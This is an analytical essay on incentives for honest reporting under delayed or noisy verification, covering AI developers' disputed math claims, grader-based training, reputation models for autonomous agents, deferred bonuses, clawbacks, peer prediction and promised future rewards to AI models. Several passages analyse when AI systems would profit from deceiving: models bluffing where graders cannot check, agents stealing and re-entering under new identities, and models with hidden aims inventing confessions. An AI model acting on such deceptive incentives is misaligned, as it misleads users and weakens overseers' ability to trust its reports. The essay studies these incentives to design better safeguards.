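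A developer can also lengthen the lag by withholding its evidence. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof for about a month because they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, disputes OpenAI's description of some of the material as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, since it contains no Higgs field. The post also objects that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the committee's caution only protected the claim from challenge. That caution would have made more sense if OpenAI had held back the announcement too.

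Studies of AI's effects on people have taken even longer to correct. In September 2024, *Science* published a finding that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20 percent. At least 16 months later, the journal issued a formal warning about the paper because its authors had found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's news roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The authors say the finding holds in a new analysis. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that had hundreds of citations before its publisher retracted it in 2026.

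### Forecasts and statements about safety

How long it takes to check a forecast depends on the date it concerns. If a model predicts in 2026 what will happen in 2030, nobody can check the prediction before 2030, however much effort they put in.

A claim that an AI system is safe may never be settled, because even a year without incidents doesn't prove it. One serious incident can refute the claim, but only if somebody notices the incident and makes it public, and the developer often holds the only full records of what its system did. For such claims, the detection probability q may be a bigger problem than the lag.

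Errors in tests can also lead to wrong judgements about safety. OpenAI says that tracking models' ability to program on their own is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anyone who relied on SWE-bench Verified to measure this ability before February 2026 may have misjudged a model without knowing it.

### Who made the claim

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected right away. The site calls a problem open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The model's output was useful, but the company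 described it falsely. In the case of the withdrawn manuscripts, the model itself wrote an invalid argument, which OpenAI passed on.

In both cases, the company bears most of any loss of trust. OpenAI accepts this for its mathematics. "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results," a spokesperson said of an earlier set of results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). But the reporting game assumes that whoever decides what to report also loses the future trust, and with AI, several parties could fill that role.

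A session with a user may last minutes, and if the model keeps no memory of the session, nothing that happens afterwards can affect it. A model version lasts longer, until its developer replaces it, and the developer may last for decades.

Suppose a version stays in service for six months on average and faces a steady risk of replacement. Its continuous replacement rate is then 2 per year, and adding a discount rate of 10 percent gives r = 2.1. The earlier formula for the longest tolerable lag implies that the version would stay honest only if the truth came out within about four months when v = g, or nine months when v = 4g. The table applies the same average lifetime to the cases above.

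| Claim | Time until the problem came out | Chance that the version is still in service |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts withdrawn in October 2026 | 1 day | 99% |
| First Proof attempt that proved wrong | 6 days | 97% |
| Study of ChatGPT and learning | at least 7 months | at most 31% |
| Study of chatbots and conspiracy theories | at least 16 months | at most 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified as a fair test | 18 months | 5% |

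These percentages are illustrative, because some of the models were never on sale and versions differ in how long they last. If the developer has already announced a retirement date, the chance is zero for any claim that matures after that date. Users may also learn that a claim about a version was wrong only after they have switched to its successor, which may not share the fault.

### What training rewards

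The limits of four and nine months apply only to a model trained to act as though its reputation mattered. Its developer receives the fees, so without such training, the model's honesty need not depend on when, or whether, users will check its claims.

Developers can instead try to train honesty directly. In one common method, a model answers many questions, a grader scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose "I don't know" scores 0.3. A definite claim scores 1 if it passes a check and −k if the check flags it. With the usual error rates, a false claim scores 1 − q(1 + k) on average and a true one 1 − p(1 + k). Training then favours true claims over "I don't know", and "I don't know" over false claims, if

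p(1 + k) < 0.7 < q(1 + k).

The discount factor doesn't appear, so the result doesn't depend on how patient the model is. Some penalty k works whenever q exceeds p, however slightly. For example, k = 1 is enough when q = 0.4 and p = 0.3, values at which immediate checks could not keep even a very patient adviser honest. A low score in training doesn't destroy a valuable relationship the way clients' distrust does, so developers can tolerate many false alarms as long as the average is right.

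A grader has to score a model's answers during training. If a forecast cannot be checked for two years, the grader must judge it by how convincing it looks now. If the grader finds confident forecasts more convincing, training will make the model more confident, whether or not its forecasts are right. Late results can still improve the next version, but by then the current one will have been giving advice for some time.

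Some false claims are also harder to catch than others. With k = 1, training favours a false claim over "I don't know" wherever q is below 0.35, so a model could learn to be honest about arithmetic and to bluff about obscure history. Even if a model is honest about claims that a grader can check, it may not be honest about the rest. Training can replace reputation where the truth is available early, but those are also the cases where reputation works best.

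### When an agent can start again under a new name

Some AI agents may take payments and build up public ratings in their own name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when the risk of losing such a rating is enough to keep an agent honest. One of their examples is a proposed standard for agents that trade on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The standard gives each agent a lasting identity and a feedback record, but doesn't tie that identity to a verified person or company.

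In the model, customers entrust more business to an agent with a better and longer record. An honest agent keeps a fee f on each dollar of business. The agent can instead steal a share θ of the money customers currently entrust to it, pay a fixed cost to re-enter the market, and start again with a poor record. A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal.

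The condition is simplest when reputations change very slowly. A dollar of business per period is worth f/(1 − δ) in honest fees and θ if stolen once. If

θ > f/(1 − δ),

each additional dollar of business adds more to the gain from stealing than to the value of honesty, so temptation rises with reputation.

Suppose f = 0.06 and θ = 0.7, the paper's main numerical values, and the best possible record attracts $1 million of business per period. Re-entry costs $50,000, and a new identity attracts $10,000 of business per period. If δ is 0.9, staying honest is worth $600,000 to an agent with the best record. Stealing brings $700,000, or about $655,000 after accounting for re-entry, which is still more than honesty is worth, so the agent steals. An agent with $400,000 of business per period stays honest, because re-entry costs too much relative to what it could take. Stealing becomes more profitable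 than honesty above about $446,000 of business per period. If δ is 0.95, the agent never steals, however good its reputation.

If agents are impatient, customers who rely on ratings could therefore be safest with an agent of middling reputation. The simple pattern no longer holds when reputations change faster, and in the simulations a better record can affect temptation differently for different agents.

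Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that must start again after misconduct with one that keeps its identity and only gets a worse score. Other things equal, the forced restart deters theft more, because the agent loses its long record as well as its good score. This is compatible with the usual worry about easily obtained new names, because the agent in the model cannot choose between the two penalties, whereas a real one would pick the milder. A new name is harmful when taking it is easier for an agent than repairing a bad record.

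Another possible penalty is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals. This reduces the gain from stealing, but it also ties up honest agents' money, so they put less effort into their work.

The model assumes that customers detect every theft immediately and never accuse an honest agent. An agent that could steal for several periods before anyone noticed would be more tempted to do so than these figures suggest. The paper also contains no data on real agents.

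A developer that replaces a criticised version with a new one under the same brand is more like the agent that keeps its identity. Users may treat the new version as a fresh start while still trusting the brand. The developer would then keep much of the trust it should have lost because of the old version's mistakes.

### What developers lose

There is some evidence that a developer's name is valuable because it gets the developer's work read. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of OpenAI's October manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

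Developers may not lose this attention when they are wrong. The Erdős episode embarrassed OpenAI, and its researchers admitted the mistake, but experts still examined its First Proof attempts four months later. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. That would be the kind of coordinated response the reporting game requires, but the association's main complaint was that OpenAI had published hundreds of files at once. Other mathematicians were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard University, who spoke of the start of a new era.

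The methods researchers use to study auditors are hard to apply to AI developers. An event study needs a share price, which a privately owned developer doesn't have. At a large technology company, AI may be too small a part of the business for one false claim to move the price. An incident can also be good news for investors, since a system that does something alarming may be more capable than they thought.

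Lost customers are also hard to count while the market is growing quickly. Suppose a developer's revenue would have doubled in a year, but a scandal costs it 10 percent of its business. Its revenue still rises by 80 percent, and an observer may conclude that customers did not care. To measure the loss, researchers would need to compare the developer with a similar one that had no scandal. The growth would also distort an event study, because investors' expectations change for many reasons at once.

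However, since growth in both v and g works like a lower r, it can strengthen the deterrent while hiding the evidence for it.

### The case for stronger discipline

A developer with an r of 0.1 could tolerate a lag of 6.9 years when v = g, longer than any lag in the table. If users hold the developer responsible for every version's output, the short life of each version matters much less. The developer also controls training, so if it cares about future trust, it can train the model to behave honestly. This works only if the people who approve a release share the developer's long view. Like partners in an audit firm, they may gain from a bold claim now and leave before anyone disproves it.

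AI systems are also easier to test than people. The adviser's clients waited 33 years for the 132 results that made them suspect she occasionally lied. Copies of a model can answer 132 test questions in minutes, and the result applies to every copy of that version. If honest answers are never wrong, a test of 300 random questions has a 95 percent chance of catching a model that lies in 1 percent of its answers.

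Testing works only if the model treats test questions like real ones, the examiner knows the answers, and those answers weren't in the model's training data. Published questions may fail on the last point, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. New questions about future events avoid that problem, but examiners can't check the answers until the outcomes are known.

Computers can also do some of the checking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean certificate for each result. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and another 17 hours to translate and verify it. A mathematician might need months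 to check such a proof by hand.

Even then, a person must confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof on September 8, and four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different solutions. Comparing a claim with its code is still a much smaller task than checking a whole proof. But only about 42 percent of the main results in the October release had Lean versions, and Lean can't prove that a forecast will come true.

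## Measures against late and noisy verification

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, but no comparable check exists for an audit opinion or a five-year forecast. Someone who wants honest reports of that kind has to change the reporter's incentives in another way. An employer can hold back pay so that the reporter loses more if she is exposed. Receivers can examine a few reports early, or score reports without waiting for the truth. They can also tie the reporter to a lasting identity, so that she cannot escape a late discovery by leaving.

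### Pay held back until the truth comes out

Suppose an employer sets aside an amount B when the adviser makes a report and pays it to her after T years, unless a check has flagged the report by then. If checks never flag honest reports, a lie costs her B with probability q, T years from now. She reports honestly if

q·e^(−rT)·B ≥ g.

If lying gains $100, r is 0.1, the lag is three years and q is 0.5, the hold-back must be at least $270. It rises to $544 if the lag is ten years, or to $540 if the lag stays at three years but checks catch only a quarter of lies.

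A hold-back can deter a reporter who is about to retire, but the threat of losing trust cannot. The r of 0.1 includes a 5 percent yearly chance that the reporter leaves. If the contract pays the hold-back on schedule even after the reporter has left, that chance no longer matters and $232 is enough.

With false alarms, an honest adviser also forfeits the money with probability p, so only the difference between q and p deters her from lying:

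(q − p)·e^(−rT)·B ≥ g.

If p is 0.1, the hold-back rises from $270 to $337, and false alarms cost an honest adviser an average of $25 in today's money. The employer can make up for this with higher basic pay, as the single permanent client could in the earlier example. If p is 0.4, the hold-back must be $1,350 and the average loss is $400, so few employers could use a hold-back.

### How long to wait

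A longer wait makes the reward less valuable to the reporter, but it also gives lies more time to surface. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies this trade-off for an employee who takes one hidden action whose effects emerge gradually. If she is risk-neutral and cannot lose more than her pay, the employer should pay the bonus only for the record that points most strongly to good conduct, which here is a record without flags.

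In a 2019 version, Hoffmann and colleagues measure the evidence by its *informativeness*, I(t). In our case, this is 1 minus the chance that a liar still has a clean record at time t divided by the chance that an honest reporter does. It can only grow, because the employer can always ignore later evidence. If the employee has no attractive alternative job, the best date to pay her is the one that maximises

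e^(−Δr·t)·I(t),

where Δr is the difference between her discount rate and the employer's. The employer should wait until informativeness grows no faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of making her wait.

Suppose lies surface at a steady rate of 0.5 a year and honest reports are never flagged. Then I(t) is the chance that a lie has surfaced by time t. The adviser discounts at 10 percent a year and the employer at 5 percent. The table shows the hold-back that outweighs a gain of $100.

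| Years until payment | Chance that a lie has surfaced | Hold-back | Cost to the employer in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | $281 | $267 |
| 3 | 78% | $174 | $150 |
| 4.8 | 91% | $178 | $140 |
| 10 | 99% | $274 | $166 |

The employer's cost is lowest with a wait of about 4.8 years. If honest reports were also flagged at a rate of 0.1 a year, the best wait would be about 5.5 years.

The wait is shorter for an employee with good offers elsewhere. The employer has to match those offers anyway, so waiting for better evidence no longer saves it money, and it should pay as soon as the evidence is good enough to deter lying. If the adviser's total pay must be worth $200 to her, the wait is 1.4 years. When much of the evidence arrives late, the best contract may split the pay into an early payment, mainly to keep her in the job, and a later one based on the new evidence.

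### What clawbacks recover

A *clawback* lets an employer recover pay that an employee has already received. The employee gets the money sooner than under a hold-back, but the employer may struggle to get it back. Remesal (2018), in *Clawback Provisions, Executive Pay, and Accounting Manipulation*, shows that when clawbacks are hard to enforce, a company that adopts one may do best to also shift pay towards the long term.

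The United States requires listed companies to have a clawback policy. If a company corrects its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay that executives received in the previous three years because of the wrong figures, whether or not anyone was at fault. Executives return only the excess, so one who made an honest mistake keeps the pay that the correct figures would have earned.

That limit also makes the rule a weak deterrent. If B is no larger than g, the hold-back condition fails whenever detection is late or uncertain. With a three-year lag and a q of 0.5, an executive who inflates her bonus by $100 expects to lose only $37 in today's money. To deter her, the fear of lost trust or prosecution would have to offset the remaining $63 of expected gain.

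Companies have rarely recovered bonuses so far. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counts two clawbacks in 2024, when 289 companies reported correcting an error, and eight in 2025, when 235 did. Many corrections don't affect the figures that determine bonuses, so a company that recovered nothing didn't necessarily ignore the rule. Even the largest recoveries have been small. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) mentions that Macy's recovered $600,000 in bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery costs over three years.

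The same article describes a working paper by Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger that compares companies newly subject to the rule with those that already had clawbacks. The newly affected companies did not raise chief executives' pay to compensate for the risk, but they hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner. These changes are signs of greater care, but they don't show whether the accounts became more accurate. Schonberger notes that errors often take years to surface, so nobody will be able to measure the effect on misreporting for some time.

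Earlier, voluntary clawbacks have a longer record. Chan, Chen and colleagues note in *Substitution between real and accruals-based earnings management* that these clawbacks reduced misstatements. But some companies began to manage their earnings through business decisions instead of the accounts. For example, a manager can raise this year's profit by postponing useful spending and then report the higher figure truthfully. According to Chan and colleagues, this temporarily improved profitability and share performance at companies under pressure to meet earnings targets, but the trend reversed after three years. Biddle, Chan and Joo (2020) similarly find that managers with a lot of performance-based pay responded to clawbacks by shifting investment from research towards capital spending, which made investment less efficient. A clawback can therefore make reports more honest while leading managers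 to make worse business decisions.

Corrections and pay recoveries may also become harder to track. In November 2026 the SEC proposed removing the boxes on annual reports in which companies declare them, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). The National Law Review's counts rely on those boxes, though companies would still have to recover the pay without them.

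### When the employer wants the wrong thing

British regulators have gone further and told banks to delay bonuses. They have since cut the time senior bankers wait for their full bonus from eight years to four, and now let banks pay part of it from the first year (Bank of England, *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*).

Whether this weakens the deterrent depends on how quickly misconduct surfaces. Suppose for simplicity that the bank pays the whole bonus at the end of the period, and r is 0.1. If misconduct surfaces at a rate of 0.5 a year, a dishonest banker's expected loss per pound of bonus, in today's money, rises from 44 pence to 58. At a rate of 0.1 a year, it falls from 25 pence to 22. A single waiting period therefore cannot suit both a trader whose losses appear within months and a lender whose loans take a decade to fail.

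A more basic objection is that regulators set the waiting period but banks still choose everything else about the pay. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, analyse banks whose shareholders want too much risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank if it fails. These shareholders can respond to a deferral rule by changing salaries or the size of bonuses. The rule reduces risk only if it raises the cost of rewarding recklessness relative to the cost of rewarding prudence. In their model, a moderate delay reliably reduces risk when bankers have attractive outside offers, but a very long delay always increases it. They would rather require shareholders to put more of their own money at stake, which gives the bank itself a reason to be prudent.

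Holding back a reporter's bonus works best if the receivers of her reports, or someone acting for them, decide when to pay it. This matters whenever her employer gains from her false reports. A company that wants flattering accounts, for example, can hold back its accountant's bonus for ten years and still design the bonus to reward flattery.

### Checking a few reports early

Checking a small share of reports straight away can deter lies better than checking all of them late. When the bribe equals her fee, the adviser with a δ of 0.95 lies in her five-year forecasts, even though clients eventually learn the truth about every one. Suppose an inspector examines each forecast with probability a before the adviser writes the next one, and can tell from her working papers what she believed. If clients drop her for good when the inspector finds a lie, a replaces q in the earlier condition for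 missed lies. To deter her from lying, the inspector must then examine at least 5.3 percent of forecasts if the bribe equals her fee, and 21 percent if it is four times her fee. An inspector who recognises only half of the lies must examine twice as many forecasts in either case.

Inspecting a random selection of reports costs less than inspecting them all, but it doesn't protect honest reporters from an inspector's mistakes. It reduces q and p in the same proportion, so q/p and a patient reporter's average loss from false alarms stay the same. Reviewing results in batches can reduce that loss, but only under the demanding conditions described earlier.

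The inspector must also keep secret which reports will be checked, because a reporter who knew could safely lie in all her others. Such secrecy failed when KPMG obtained inspection lists. A reporter who expects an inspection can also write working papers that support her lie. Early checks are therefore most useful when someone other than the reporter has already produced the evidence, such as a bank's own record of a client's balance.

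In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) test random audits with language models. One GPT-4.1 agent plays a trader who proposes trades, and another plays a risk manager who approves or rejects them. The trader can attach short claims that the risk manager can check, for example that the risk is within an agreed limit. If the trader gains V when a bad trade gets through and loses L when an audit exposes it, the probability of detection must be at least V/(V + L) to deter bad trades, ignoring the cost of writing the claims. With L = 4V, that is 20 percent.

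In the experiment, approval of borderline trades collapsed when the trader attached no claims, even though these trades were within the limits. With claims, the risk manager rarely approved bad trades, whatever the frequency of audits or the incentive to lie. The claims evidently helped honest traders get approval. But because bad approvals were rare at every audit rate, the experiment shows little about how many audits it takes to deter a liar. It also did not vary how late the risk manager's checks came or how often they were wrong.

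Before trusting an AI agent with real work, users can also give it a task they created and already know the answer to, as *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes. An independent examiner could do this once for many users and publish the full test so that others can repeat it. Neither check helps if the provider later replaces the model without telling anyone.

### Paying for agreement with better-informed people

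When nobody will learn the truth in time, or ever, *peer prediction* can pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies this idea to a sequence of forecasts. Each participant sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, and when it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the truth. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and the others earn money for moving the forecast towards the final value. Because the closing time is random, a participant doesn't know when she makes her forecast whether she will be one of the last few.

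For a yes-or-no question, let m be the previous forecast of "yes", f the participant's own forecast, and z the final one. Her payment is

z·ln(f/m) + (1 − z)·ln((1 − f)/(1 − m)).

Suppose the previous forecast is 50 percent, the adviser believes 70 percent and the final forecast is 80 percent. If a unit is worth $100, she earns 100 × (0.8 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.6), or about $17, for stating her belief. If she had claimed 30 percent instead, she would have lost $34.

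The formula rewards a participant for predicting the final forecast, which may differ from the truth. If later participants believe her report and add what they know, her best guess of the final forecast is her own honest belief. She might still exaggerate, because her report influences later participants and confident agreement earns a larger reward than uncertain agreement. If later participants contribute enough independent information, her influence becomes too weak for exaggeration to increase her reward.

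The number of later participants needed to guarantee honesty depends on how much each one knows. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and that each person privately receives a hint that is right 70 percent of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues' condition then guarantees a participant's honesty if 14 more people contribute after her. If the hints are right only 55 percent of the time, the condition requires 144. It therefore requires more people for questions that people know less about, which are also the questions where a substitute for the truth would be most useful.

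The proof also assumes that participants are rational, start from the same beliefs and know this about each other, and that their private information is independent given the true answer. Even then, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. In another, everyone repeats the first forecast. Participants would then earn only the flat fees, which makes this equilibrium less attractive than in schemes that reward any agreement.

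*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble, since nothing outside it determines the value of a forecast. It discusses a 2019 prediction market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications ran so late that the organisers settled the market at its final prices, which turned out to have predicted about 75 percent of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected the organisers to use the actual results, so this accuracy does not show how well a market would do if traders knew it would settle at its own prices.

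Under the stated assumptions, no trader gains by being the only one to depart from honest forecasting, so the objection goes too far if it means that honest forecasts have no support. But the episode suggests a safer design, in which organisers could settle a few randomly chosen questions on the actual results and the rest on the final forecasts, without announcing in advance which are which. Traders would then have some reason to care about the truth on every question, as they did in 2019.

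Shared errors are a greater danger, especially among language models. Mittal notes that models trained on similar data and given similar prompts often make the same mistakes, so most of them can be confidently wrong at once. Suppose a better-informed model estimates the chance of "yes" at 10 percent but predicts that the others will settle on 80 percent whatever it reports. If the previous forecast is 50 percent, the model loses $117 by reporting its own estimate and earns $19 by repeating the common error. The payment rule therefore discourages the report that could have corrected the others. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help, because they provide no independent information.

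### Identities that last, and money at stake

A lasting identity lowers r, since the reporter can still lose her reputation when an old lie surfaces. But the provider of an AI agent may replace the model while keeping the agent's identity, and the agent's record is useful to receivers only if it describes the model they are about to use.

Mittal therefore proposes records that expire. For instance, an agent might state that, with a given version of its model, it summarises a type of contract clause correctly 91 percent of the time on a named test, and that this claim is valid for 30 days. Changing the model would cancel the earlier evidence and require new tests. This protects users if the model gets worse. But if the whole record expired with each version, a provider could escape the consequences of its old claims by releasing an update.

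It seems better to discard evidence of what a model can do when the model is replaced, but to keep on a provider's record any proof that it made false claims. Platforms that weight agents' reports by past accuracy face the same choice whenever an agent changes its model.

Mittal also suggests that agents stake money on their claims and forfeit it if someone confirms that a claim was wrong. A stake works like a hold-back, except that the reporter puts up the money herself. With a gain of $100, a three-year lag, a q of 0.5 and an r of 0.1, the stake, like the hold-back, must be $270. An honest reporter gets it back after three years, but it is then worth only $200 in today's money, so she loses $70. If the stake earned interest at 10 percent a year, $200 would be enough at any lag, and an honest reporter would lose nothing. Ordinary deposits pay less than that, and a newcomer may not have $200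 to lock up for each report.

Staking also penalizes honest mistakes as heavily as lies, so it rewards agents for knowing their limits and only indirectly for honesty. When agents delegate to each other, it may be unclear which one was wrong. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 percent of the time, the final answer is right only about 61 percent of the time, and when it is wrong, someone has to determine which agent should forfeit its stake.

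Whoever does the checking may also be dishonest. Mittal proposes that independent examiners post bonds of their own and that users compare the examiners' ratings with their own experience. He accepts that a provider and an examiner could still profit by colluding until users have seen enough results, and that some abilities are expensive to test again. He argues that honest providers would separate themselves from the rest, but this holds only if keeping up a false claim costs more than the provider gains from it. When checks are late or rare, that cost is low unless the stakes are large.

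### Rewards that an AI system collects later

Hold-backs could in principle apply to an AI system itself. Developers today may be unable to tell whether a model's account of its aims or past actions is honest, but in ten years they might have tools good enough to tell. A developer could keep the model and its records, and promise to reward it later if its reports turn out to have been honest. The reward might be computing time, or money spent according to the model's preferences.

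The model must also believe the promise. If it thinks the developer will pay an honest model with probability b, the condition for honesty becomes

b·q·e^(−rT)·B ≥ g.

If the gain is $100, the wait is ten years, r is 0.1, q is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the reward must be worth at least $604 to the model. If b is 0.1 instead, the reward must be worth at least $3,020.

A model has good reasons to think b is low. Once the model has reported honestly, the developer has what it wanted and saves money by not paying. The developer may no longer exist in ten years, and a model cannot sue. In the experiments on reputation described earlier, researchers promised language models fees that existed only in the prompt, so a model that has read about them may mistake a sincere offer for another test.

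The developer is now making a claim that nobody can check for years, and the model has to decide whether to rely on it. Paying small rewards for reports that can be verified within weeks would help the developer build a record of keeping its word. But an opportunistic developer would pay those too, just as the adviser may be honest in forecasts that are checked quickly while lying in the slow ones. Handing the money to an independent trustee under published terms would be more convincing, if the model could confirm that the trustee exists.

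The model must also want the reward, and want it enough despite the ten-year wait. A model that cares about nothing beyond the current conversation gains nothing from computing time in 2036. Developers could try to train it to care, but if they could reliably choose a model's values, they could train it to value honesty and would not need the promise. The scheme is therefore useful mainly for a model that has acquired lasting aims its developer did not intend.

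Such a model might spend its reward on aims that harm people. The developer could limit this risk by capping the reward or excluding some uses, but each restriction makes the reward less valuable to the model. A model that expects payment for admitting to hidden aims might also invent a confession, so the developer should pay only after the later tools confirm the report. If those tools never arrive, q is zero, and no promised reward gives the model a reason to be honest.
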